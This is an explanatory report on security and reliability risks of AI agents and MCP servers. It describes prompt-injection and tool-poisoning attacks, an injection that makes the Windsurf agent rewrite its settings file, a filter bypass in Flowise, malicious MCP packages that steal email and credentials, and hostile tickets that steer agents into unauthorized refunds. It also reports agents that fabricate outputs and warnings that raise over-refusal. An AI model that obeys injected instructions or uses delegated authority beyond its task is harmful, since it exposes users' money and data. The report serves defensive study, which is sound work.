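Because fixes are slow, Shi and colleagues tested a way to protect users of a flawed server without changing its code. Their system, SpellSmith, rewrites each tool's description to explain what harm the tool could do, which arguments might carry hostile input and which requests the model should refuse. It also prompts the model to reconsider each call before making it. SpellSmith influences the model through the same text that attackers use for tool poisoning.

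The researchers wrote 792 malicious prompts aimed at real flaws in MCP servers and tried them on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one successful attack.

| Tool description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
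| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 9.09% | 0.13% |

The lowest rate, 0.13%, is one prompt out of 792. Most of the improvement came from asking the model to reconsider, which worked well even with the original descriptions. A warning about the wrong flaw was nearly as effective as one about the right flaw, and more effective than a general warning. This suggests that the warnings did more to make the model cautious overall than to help it recognise particular attacks.

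A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate requests. Both of Shi and colleagues' measures count successful attacks, so they don't show how often this happened. A company would need to know that before rewriting the descriptions of tools its staff depend on.

SpellSmith also leaves the flaw in place. It can help only when a request passes through the model, and an attacker who can contact the server directly can bypass the model.

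### Servers open to anyone

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a security review that the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2026, reports that many MCP implementations have no authentication, meaning that they don't check who is calling. Others check the caller's identity but don't distinguish between, for example, permission to read a record and permission to delete it. If the shop's payments server had no authentication, anyone who could reach it over the network could call `issue_refund` without a ticket or a model.

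Servers often end up open by accident. In an example from the NSA, a developer sets up a simple weather server without restrictions, and someone later adapts it to handle sensitive data about the people or property at each location. Test tools can create the same exposure. MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, accepted input without verifying it, so an attacker could run code on the machine. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1.

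The NSA recommends that companies regularly scan their own networks for MCP servers that lack a login, run outdated software or were installed without approval. It advises comparing each scan with the last, since a server can change the port it listens on.

The available counts cover only servers that are visible from the internet. The security company OX Security found more than 7,000 for a report published in April 2026. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post about that research, gives the exact figure as 7,374, from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They included 915 installations of the agent workflow builder LangFlow that an attacker could take over without logging in. Scans from the internet can't find servers inside company networks, so nobody knows how many of those are open to every employee, or to an intruder who has compromised one employee's laptop.

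### A design flaw or a developer's mistake?

OX Security's report started a dispute about who is responsible for such weaknesses. The report concerns servers that run on the same computer as the AI application. The application starts the server with a command from its settings and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output, a method called stdio. Anthropic's official development kits for MCP pass that command to the operating system without checking it.

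OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a critical flaw in MCP's architecture. The company says the kits will run any command, even one that doesn't start an MCP server. In that case, the application reports an error, but only after the command has run.

This is dangerous when someone other than the computer's owner can change the command. OX Security found several ways to do so:

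- Some agent platforms let visitors enter server settings on a web page, in certain cases without logging in.
- Flowise, another tool for building agents, accepted only certain commands, but the researchers got around its filter.
- In the coding editor Windsurf, injected text could make the agent edit the settings file, and the editor then ran the new command without asking the user.
- The researchers also submitted a harmless test server to 11 registries, the public catalogues from which people install MCP servers, and nine published it.

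OX Security says it ran commands on six live commercial platforms. It lists ten affected products and marks three of them as patched.

Anthropic received the findings in January 2026 and declined to change the protocol. According to flyingpenguin, which reprints the replies, Anthropic wrote that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain, which makes a widely used agent framework, replied that application developers must check input from untrusted sources. Cursor's developers pointed out that users have to approve a change to the settings file. flyingpenguin sides firmly with OX Security, and its author promotes a competing product, but the replies match what other outlets report. According to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* on bdtechtalks, the maintainers argue for flexibility because a universal standard shouldn't limit what developers can start.

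The maintainers' reasoning, given in the project-wide Model Context Protocol *Security Policy*, is that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that stdio "is not a sandbox". Companies that want to limit what a local server can do must isolate it themselves.

This answer is convincing when users choose the program, because anyone who installs a program has already decided to run it. It is less convincing for OX Security's most serious cases, in which a website visitor or someone who planted text chooses the program. Even there, much of the fault lies with the platform's developers, who let untrusted input determine what the computer runs. This is the same mistake as command injection, and developers can correct it in their own products, as some on OX Security's list did.

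OX Security's strongest point is that so many teams made this mistake. A safer default in the official kits would protect products whose developers never read the guidance. The company proposed four changes:

1. The kits would start only programs declared in advance in a manifest, a file that lists what a server may run.
2. They would block high-risk commands by default.
3. Developers who need commands that change at run time would have to switch on a "dangerous mode".
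4. Registries would require manifests signed by developers whose identity they had verified.

Flowise already had a list of approved commands, and OX Security got past it in one step, which is evidence against blocking commands as a fix. flyingpenguin concludes that individual developers can't solve the problem, but a similar list in the official kits could fail in the same way. Requiring a manifest looks more promising, because a visitor to a web page could no longer supply a new command. A manifest requirement would not stop a user from installing a malicious server with a valid manifest, which is presumably why OX Security also wants registries to verify developers.

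SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that Anthropic did change its security guidance to advise caution when using such servers. Model Context Protocol now also lists the isolation of local servers among the topics for its working group on connections.

OX Security's headline figures make the problem look larger than its evidence shows. Its report cites more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations. The download figure counts every copy of the affected software, and most copies may run on computers where no outsider can change the settings. The 200,000 is an upper estimate; the researchers found about 7,000 servers.

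The NSA's review, published a month later, supports parts of both positions. It describes MCP's original design as "flexible and underspecified", which is close to OX Security's complaint. It also concludes that security is "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees", and directs most of its advice to the companies and developers who use MCP. Buyers can therefore infer almost nothing about a product's security from a vendor's claim that it supports MCP.

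The NSA reviewed the November 2025 version of the protocol, so its concerns about attackers taking over sessions apply less to systems that have moved to the July 2026 version. The NSA's main conclusion still holds, because the current specification only recommends safeguards such as human approval of tool calls.

### Malicious and compromised packages

Developers rarely write all of an agent's software themselves. They install packages from public collections such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), and a package can contain code that its users would not have agreed to run.

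The first known malicious MCP server was postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. It was a copy of a legitimate project of the same name, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. The first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent the publisher a hidden copy of every email. Koi Security, whose software had flagged the package as suspicious, published its findings on 25 September.

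When the model called the tool to send an email, the tool sent it along with an extra copy. The package contained no hostile instructions for the model, so the agent was not fooled in the way the previous section described. An employee who approved each call would have seen the right recipient and the right text. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* notes that the emails could include password reset links and invoices.

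ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, counted more than 1,643 downloads before npm removed the package. Koi Security estimated from weekly downloads that the publisher may have received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* cautions that the real number is unknown and may be smaller. It adds that removing the package from npm did not help people who had already installed it.

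Attacks in 2026 reached better-known software and took more than email.

| Case | Public report | How the malicious code reached users | Scale and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied skills | 7 August 2026 | Attackers copied existing skills and added code later | One family had 1.7 million downloads |
| MemTensor memory packages | 23 September 2026 | Attackers obtained the developers' publishing tokens | Three malicious versions on npm, one on PyPI |
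| Microsoft Agent Framework | 18 November 2026 | Attackers published two versions of the real package on PyPI | Both versions appeared within 33 minutes |
| Fake cryptocurrency MCP servers | 26 November 2026 | Users installed them from GitHub | Attackers' wallets took in about $49,900 from February |

The skills case resembles postmark-mcp because the attackers first offered something useful and later added code that steals passwords and tokens. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* attributes the findings to the security company Zenity Labs. Some people will have downloaded a skill before it became malicious, so the 1.7 million downloads are not a count of victims.

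MemTensor's packages give agents a memory that lasts between conversations. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) describes how attackers broke into the automated process that publishes new versions. The malicious program in the npm package ran when the agent's gateway started or when the agent recalled a memory, and it received the text of the user's prompt. It collected keys for cloud services and code repositories, and tokens for publishing on npm and PyPI, which attackers can use to compromise more packages.

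The Microsoft case undermines the common advice to install software only from trusted publishers. Agent Framework is Microsoft's own software for building agents, and two malicious versions, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, appeared under its real name. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud service Azure and for GitHub Actions, which many companies use to build and release software. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* explains that the code ran every time Python started. It could therefore run even when nobody was using an agent. PyPI no longer offers either version, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026).

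The fake servers on GitHub claimed to let an agent check a user's points on two cryptocurrency exchanges. They installed one program that stole data and another that tampered with the clipboard, which people use to copy wallet addresses. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), summarising research by the security company Apiiro, notes that the programs were installed as soon as the agent's software started the server. Asking the user to approve tool calls therefore gave no protection, because the installation came before the first call. The operation's wallets had received money since February, some nine months before Apiiro's report, but the operation also used other fake projects and may have added the MCP servers late.

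Registries could catch some of this by checking submissions, but OX Security's test shows that most of them checked little in early 2026. GitHub's registry was the exception, according to SecurityWeek. But postmark-mcp would have passed a check at submission because its first 15 versions were clean.

Companies can also delay updates. One that waited two weeks before installing any new version would have avoided the malicious release of postmark-mcp, which Koi Security exposed after eight days. But the delay would also leave known flaws in place for two weeks beyond the 37 days that developers take on average to fix them. A company can exempt security fixes from the delay, but it then has to check that each fix is genuine, since an attacker who controls a package can label a malicious version as a security fix.

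## What risks does coordinating several agents add?

In the refund example, one support agent read the customer's ticket and also held the token for the payment system. Suppose the shop now moves the token to a new billing agent. The support agent still reads tickets and writes replies, but it has to ask the billing agent for every refund. This looks safer because the agent that reads strangers' messages can no longer send money, but how much safer it is depends on what the billing agent does with those requests.

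### What the orchestration layer does

The orchestration layer splits the job into steps, assigns them to the two agents, and may keep a shared memory that both can read and add to. It retries failed steps and merges the results into one answer at the end. Fixed code can make all these decisions, or a language model can make some of them while the job is running. Either way, the agents mostly exchange ordinary text, so the billing agent reads a request from the support agent in much the same way as the support agent reads a ticket.

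| Arrangement | In the shop | Where an unnoticed error goes |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | A coordinating agent collects the facts from the support agent and tells the billing agent what to pay | To the coordinator, which may catch it or pass it on |
| Chain | The support agent hands the case to the billing agent, which hands it to a bookkeeping agent | To every later agent |
| Peers | The agents discuss the claim until they agree | To all the others, and back to the agent that made it |

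*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) adds two variants. In a hybrid arrangement, agents have a coordinator but can also message each other directly. In an independent one, they work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.

Combining agents can make familiar failures more or less common and can also create new ones, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025).

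### Trusting another agent's output

Suppose the support agent writes to the billing agent, "Photo confirms damage to order A-1042, refund €48," without having opened the photo. It inferred the damage from the customer's description. The billing agent can't tell, because the handoff contains the conclusion without the evidence, so the refund goes through even though nobody checked the photo.

A hostile ticket could use the same route to get the support agent to request refunds on other orders as well. The billing agent would receive the support agent's request but not the ticket, so a filter for suspicious customer messages would have nothing to examine at that stage. Splitting the job helps only if the billing agent looks up the order and checks the claim itself.

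An error in shared memory can outlast the case it came from. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents store unverified claims and later reuse them as premises. If the support agent recorded that a customer "always sends reliable photos", the billing agent might rely on that note months later.

An agent may also treat agreement among other agents as evidence for an unsupported claim, even if they all got the claim from one source (*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, 2026). The end state is false consensus. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) says this has happened when a false statement's spread among the agents stays above a set threshold for several rounds in a row, which excludes an error that spreads briefly before another agent corrects it.

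Passing work between agents can also remove errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, measured factual inconsistencies in chains of three agents, each of which refined the previous agent's answer. The hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, with small losses in quality. But those agents were told to improve a text, and an agent whose task is to pay a refund may not reread the claim critically.

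A simple model helps to explain why discussion improves some answers and spoils others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, assumes that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents start out right, the expected change after one round is

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

Discussion among agents lowers accuracy whenever *p*, the share of agents that start out right, is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of wrong agents that discussion corrects and *b* is the share of right agents that it misleads. For example, if discussion corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 80% accuracy would fall to 78%, because although each wrong agent is three times as likely to change its answer as each right one, four times as many agents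 start out right. The formula leaves out the fact that real agents also respond to how many other agents disagree with them.

### Passing on authority without narrowing it

The task in the example was to refund €48 on one order, but the billing agent's token allows refunds on any order because the shop issued it for all of the billing agent's work. When the support agent delegates the task, it gains the use of that wider authority. This is the confused deputy problem again, with an agent in the customer's place. A token limited to refunding €48 on order A-1042 would prevent the extra refunds, whatever the support agent asked for.

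The payments server can't make up for this, because it receives a valid token from the billing agent and a request for a permitted action. The log will show an ordinary refund by the agent responsible for refunds. The same difficulty appears in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published in May 2026 with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. In its scenario, other agents have come to trust a procurement agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in that agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

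In another of the agencies' scenarios, similar to the shop example, a company gives a third-party scheduling component broad access to its support system at start-up, and the system never checks that permission again. An attacker who takes over the component can use account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and then reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Both scenarios are invented, so they show how such an attack could work but not how often it happens.

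### Loops that use up money or capacity

A single agent can get stuck in a loop, and several agents can also get stuck passing a request back and forth. The billing agent might reject a request as unclear, the support agent might reword it, and the coordinator might treat each new version as progress. Retries make this worse if several layers of software each retry failed steps. If the coordinator, the billing agent and the client each try a failing step up to three times, one fault can lead to 27 calls. Some of those calls could send money again if they reach a refund tool that doesn't recognise repeats.

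The joint guidance describes a hypothetical scenario in which a reliability failure becomes a security failure without an attacker starting it. A small flaw in the orchestration makes planning, retrieval and execution agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks, until the extra tool calls and messages strain the system. Some components fail, and agents fill the gaps with made-up outputs that later agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or misconfigured tool, whose output injects instructions into the system. The injected instructions compromise another agent, which spreads false information and gains access to sensitive data.

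An attacker can also start such a loop deliberately. The guidance mentions sponge attacks, in which someone sends inputs designed to use as much computing time or as many paid calls as possible. A fixed spending limit per job caps the damage from either kind of loop, but a job that reaches the limit stops unfinished.

### How often coordination fails

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues classified failures in 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven multi-agent frameworks. They developed a taxonomy of 14 failure modes by closely reading 150 traces, then applied it to the rest.

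| Type of failure | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Unclear specifications or roles | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Communication breakdowns, conflicting goals | 32.3% |
| Checking the result | Missing or inadequate verification | 23.5% |

Repeated steps accounted for 15.7% of failures, and agents that didn't recognise that a task was complete accounted for another 12.4%. Loops and near-loops were therefore common among the failures, though most would have been far smaller than the agencies' scenario. The percentages don't show how often runs fail or whether a single agent would have avoided these failures, since an unclear specification can mislead one agent just as easily as several.

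A company may not notice such failures. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. For example, if an agent paid a refund on a false premise, every call would succeed and the ticket would be closed. When several models judged what had gone wrong in the same runs, they sometimes disagreed.

Kim and colleagues asked whether teams of agents do better than single agents on the same tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They kept the tools and instructions the same throughout. Teams usually had three working agents, and some arrangements added a coordinator. The table shows average success rates on five of the six sets.

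| Task | One agent | With a coordinator | As peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

The execution traces suggest why the results differ so much. In the financial tasks, separate agents could start studying regulatory news, company filings and operations without waiting for one another's results. In Minecraft, a single agent made an object in three steps: finding the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. The coordinated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents, although all of them could already see the inventory.

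Across all six sets, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, compared with 47.7% for peers, 46.3% for teams with a coordinator and 45.2% for hybrids. The independent arrangement was clearly worse, at 37.0%. Communication added many turns. A single agent averaged 7.2, a coordinated team 27.7 and a hybrid 44.3. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns, but they extrapolated from much smaller teams.

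The study reports that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the traces. By the success rates above, independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, so independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as many. Once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, the amplification figure by itself had no statistically significant effect on performance.

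The comparison may also favour teams. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total computation, but their settings allowed a single agent at most ten iterations, while three agents with a coordinator could use up to 45 between them. Some of the gain in financial analysis may come from the extra iterations.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Kim and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and tends to hurt above that. If so, fewer tasks should benefit from multiple agents as models improve. The rule correctly predicted whether adding agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 checks on the software and command-line tasks, but each check used only 20 tasks and compared the single agent with whichever of four multi-agent arrangements did best.

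The statistical evidence for the rule is also weaker than the paper's conclusion implies. After the strictest correction, single-agent success still predicts performance in general, but the term that would show teams losing their advantage as single agents improve is not significant (*p* = 0.105).

On three newer models, tested only on web research, the best team outscored the single agent every time. The score rose from 45% to 48% with GPT-5.2, from 36% to 50% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and from 34% to 48% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. This is roughly what the 45% rule would predict. The study's full formula did less well, because it predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, when another arrangement was better in each case.

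*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the rule on work much like the support agent's, using simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The agent had to follow a written policy. The study compared a single agent that did all the work with a team of three agents, all running on the same model: a coordinator that talked to the customer, a database agent that made the changes, and an adviser that checked the policy. It covered six models and about 7,950 conversations, and 13 model-and-company combinations met its basic validity checks.

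The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations and tied in the other. In the 12 combinations used for the main estimate, its success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). It did worse even in the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a gain, by 13 and 22 points. Without the spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent and used 5.5 times as many tokens. A company might accept the extra token use if the team made fewer harmful mistakes, but Yang and Shi found no measurable reduction in wrongful changes to the database. Other failures were replaced by conversations that ran out of budget or in which the team did nothing.

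Part of this result comes from the team's design. The coordinator never saw the descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent did not exactly follow about three quarters of the coordinator's orders to change data. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the full study with it. In the combination that tied, switching to a different simulated customer gave the team a 10-point gain. The models included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are well behind the best models of late 2026. The study is good evidence against this particular design, and a company could easily make the same mistake.

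Many published gains from teams of agents shrink when the single model is allowed a similar number of calls. A team makes many model calls, so comparing it with one call to the same model mixes the benefit of extra attempts with any benefit from cooperation. In one comparison that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyses, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote of five separate answers, without any debate, 74.7%.

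The vote was also much cheaper. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5, that makes 20 answers. Across nine studies, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single models that drew several answers or had a comparable budget. Most of these comparisons involved questions with a checkable answer. Voting is less useful for a refund, because five runs of the same model may all believe the same false ticket.

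### When several agents do better than one

Teams of agents are most likely to succeed when the work divides into parts that agents can do separately, as in financial analysis. How the work is divided can matter more than the number of agents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a task that required a lot of reading, on which an expert's division of the work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while six systems that designed their own teams failed. It also cites a system that completed a million steps without an error by making each step a separate subtask.

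*PACE* shows mathematically that agents can tell each other something new only if they hold different information; otherwise, extra agents can add only more computation. Different information isn't sufficient, because the agents must also share the right facts and interpret them correctly. In the study's experiment, agents that each held part of the evidence debated a multiple-choice question and scored below random guessing.

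A team of agents can be worth using for its speed even when it uses tokens less efficiently. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compared teams of 5, 18 and 48 agents on a physics problem. The largest team used 936 to 979 million tokens, compared with 70 to 143 million for two agents working alone. The larger teams reached better final results in less time, but they were behind the two lone agents when compared at the same number of tokens.

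Dividing the work can also save tokens. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), a single agent used roughly four times as many input tokens as specialised agents, because it read the instructions for every role each time while they read only their own. The single agent was slightly more accurate with the reasoning model o4-mini (93.2% against 90.4%), and accuracy was almost the same with GPT-4.1.

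Improving accuracy on tickets is therefore a weak reason for the shop to add a billing agent. A better reason is to separate access to money from access to text written by strangers, provided that the billing agent checks requests independently. Ordinary software with fixed refund rules could also do that job, and a message from another agent could not make it ignore those rules.

### Break-ins through the orchestration platform

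An orchestration platform has to connect to every system its agents use, so it often stores credentials for all of them. An attacker who can run code on the platform's server may be able to use those credentials without manipulating any agent. Langflow and n8n, two open-source platforms for building workflows by connecting blocks on a screen, have both had flaws that allowed this.

| Flaw | Severity | Login needed | Versions affected | Reported exploitation |
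|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2025-34291 | 9.4 | No | Before the December 2025 fix | By May 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 9.3 | No | Before 1.9.0 | By March 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-9198 | 9.8 | No | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | By August 2026 |
| Langflow, CVE-2026-0768 | 9.8 | No | Up to 1.4.2 | By September 2026 |
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | 8.8 | Yes | Before the December 2025 fix | Yes |

In March, attackers used a basic flaw in Langflow. A publicly reachable function for building workflows accepted Python code and ran it without a sandbox, according to Paganini (2026) in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists a flaw in that catalogue once it has evidence of real attacks. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* reports that exploitation began within 20 hours of disclosure, so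 a company that installs updates weekly would probably have patched too late.

Other attacks exploited flaws that had been public for longer. Langflow's developers fixed CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025, but CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), a government alert of 29 May, warned that attackers were using it. In September, *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) reported attacks on a flaw in the part of Langflow that validates users' custom components. The flaw affects only version 1.4.2 and earlier. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reported that it let attackers run code as root, the account with full control of the machine.

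CISA listed another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-55255, in July (ThaiCERT, *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow*, 2026). None of these reports specifies how many companies attackers broke into or which credentials they took.

CISA gave US federal agencies two weeks to fix the n8n flaw, according to SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities*. The flaw required a login, but this was less of a barrier than it seems because, according to heise online's *n8n*, someone had already demonstrated how to combine it with another flaw, nicknamed Ni8mare and rated 10. In February 2026, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026) announced that versions 1.123.17 and 2.5.2 fixed a separate critical flaw, which it warned could expose or disrupt connected systems.

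Langflow version 1.9.0 fixed the flaw that attackers exploited in March but was still vulnerable to another, CVE-2026-9198. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* says this second flaw let outsiders take over default installations, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported attacks on it in August. A company could have limited the damage from both flaws, even before anyone disclosed them, by keeping the platform off the public internet and giving it only narrow, short-lived credentials.

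## How often do agents fail when no one is attacking?

No published figure shows how often companies' agents fail in ordinary use. Researchers measure agents' average success rate on test tasks. An average of 90% for a shop's support agent could mean that it handles every kind of ticket correctly nine times in ten, or that it always fails on the same tenth of tickets.

### Average success and consistency

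*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) defines three measures of success. The last column gives their values for a task in which each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success.

| Measure | Meaning | Result for eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | 90% |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds | 1 − 0.1⁸, or more than 99.99% |
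| pass^k | Chance that all *k* attempts succeed | 0.9⁸, or 43% |

The second measure, pass@k, is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has automatic tests. The shop can't do this with refunds it has already sent to a customer, so pass^k matters more to it.

A company can't calculate pass^k from a published average, because tasks differ in difficulty. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that does two tasks. It succeeds 20% of the time on the one that makes up three quarters of its work, and 80% of the time on the other. Its average success rate is 35%. Raising 35% to the eighth power gives 0.02%, but the true pass^8, weighted by each task's share of the work, is 4.2%, nearly all of it from the easier task.

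The same holds for two support agents that both average 90%. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every ticket, it would get 43% of tickets right every time in eight repeated runs. If the second always succeeds on nine tickets in ten and always fails on the tenth, it would get 90% of tickets right every time. The second agent is easier to manage if the shop can recognise the tickets it fails on and give them to an employee. Otherwise the shop gains nothing, because both agents have the same 43% chance of getting eight different, randomly chosen tickets all right.

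### Why long tasks fail more often

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single task. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, an agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9% it completes 90%, and it would need about 99.99% per step to complete 99%. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer easy questions, cites evidence that completion rates drop sharply as tasks get longer.

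The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but neither assumption is quite true of agents. An agent that misreads the refund policy at the third step will probably misapply it at later steps too. For a given average error rate, this concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so more runs finish without an error than the formula predicts.

Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired error, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. This works only for steps that can be undone. An agent can correct a draft reply, but it may not be able to recover money it has sent. If a 100-step task includes three irreversible payments, each with a 99% chance of success, and the agent repairs all its mistakes in the other steps, the task succeeds 97% of the time.

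### What the tests of late 2026 found

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar software, running each task five times. The ranking of the two strongest models depended on the measure used.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that earned full credit | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once in five runs | 47 | 36 |
| Tasks with full credit in all five runs | 9 | 15 |

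A company that chose by average score would pick Claude Opus 5.5, but GPT-6 Astra was more dependable on a single attempt. An average can also hide inconsistency. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied more between benchmark runs than any other model's, but the gains and losses cancelled out, so its overall score barely changed. The low success rates don't mean that the agents would fail on three quarters of refund tickets, because the tasks were hard and most runs by the two leading models earned at least 40% of the credit.

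The most detailed study of reliability is Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, running each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the names and formats that the tools used.

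Their measure of consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five of its runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months, even as accuracy rose. The gains were moderate on customer service tasks and barely visible on general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

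Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when an instruction was reworded. In the customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations, although the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The models' stated confidence had become more accurate on average. But on the general tasks, the newest models were no better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some were worse. A shop therefore can't assume that having an employee check the refunds the agent is unsure about will catch the wrong ones.

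Twenty-six tasks are few for comparing models. The customer-service test had 50 until other researchers found errors in 24 of them. Milletarì and Kundu show how the number of tasks limits what a test can establish. If researchers draw *M* tasks at random and run each *N* times, the variance of the average score is

(*τ*² + *E*[*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)]/*N*) / *M*

Here *ρ* is the agent's chance of success on a task, *E* is the average over tasks, and *τ*² measures how much that chance differs between tasks. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term. For an agent that averages 80%, running 26 tasks once each gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Repeating the same tasks reduces this error but doesn't remove the uncertainty about tasks that weren't tested.

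The *ExpertCrowd-SWE* results suggest that the gap between average success and consistency persists in models newer than those in the Princeton study, at least for software engineering.

### Tests of tool use over MCP

Several benchmarks, including MCP-Universe, MCP-Bench and MCP-Atlas, give agents multi-step tasks on real MCP servers. How a benchmark grades tasks affects what its score means for a company. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) compares the tools an agent called with a reference list. It separately counts runs that ended in an error, timed out or produced an answer without a tool call. It uses mock servers, so it can't show how agents cope with a slow live system.

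*DynamicMCPBench* (2026) uses live servers and grades the effects of an agent's actions, so an agent can pass by a different route from the one the test's designers planned. Each task also has "minefields", actions that the agent must not take. For the shop, a test could require exactly one refund of €48 and forbid changes to any other order. An agent that made the refund but also cancelled someone else's delivery would fail this test, though it would pass one that checked only for the refund.

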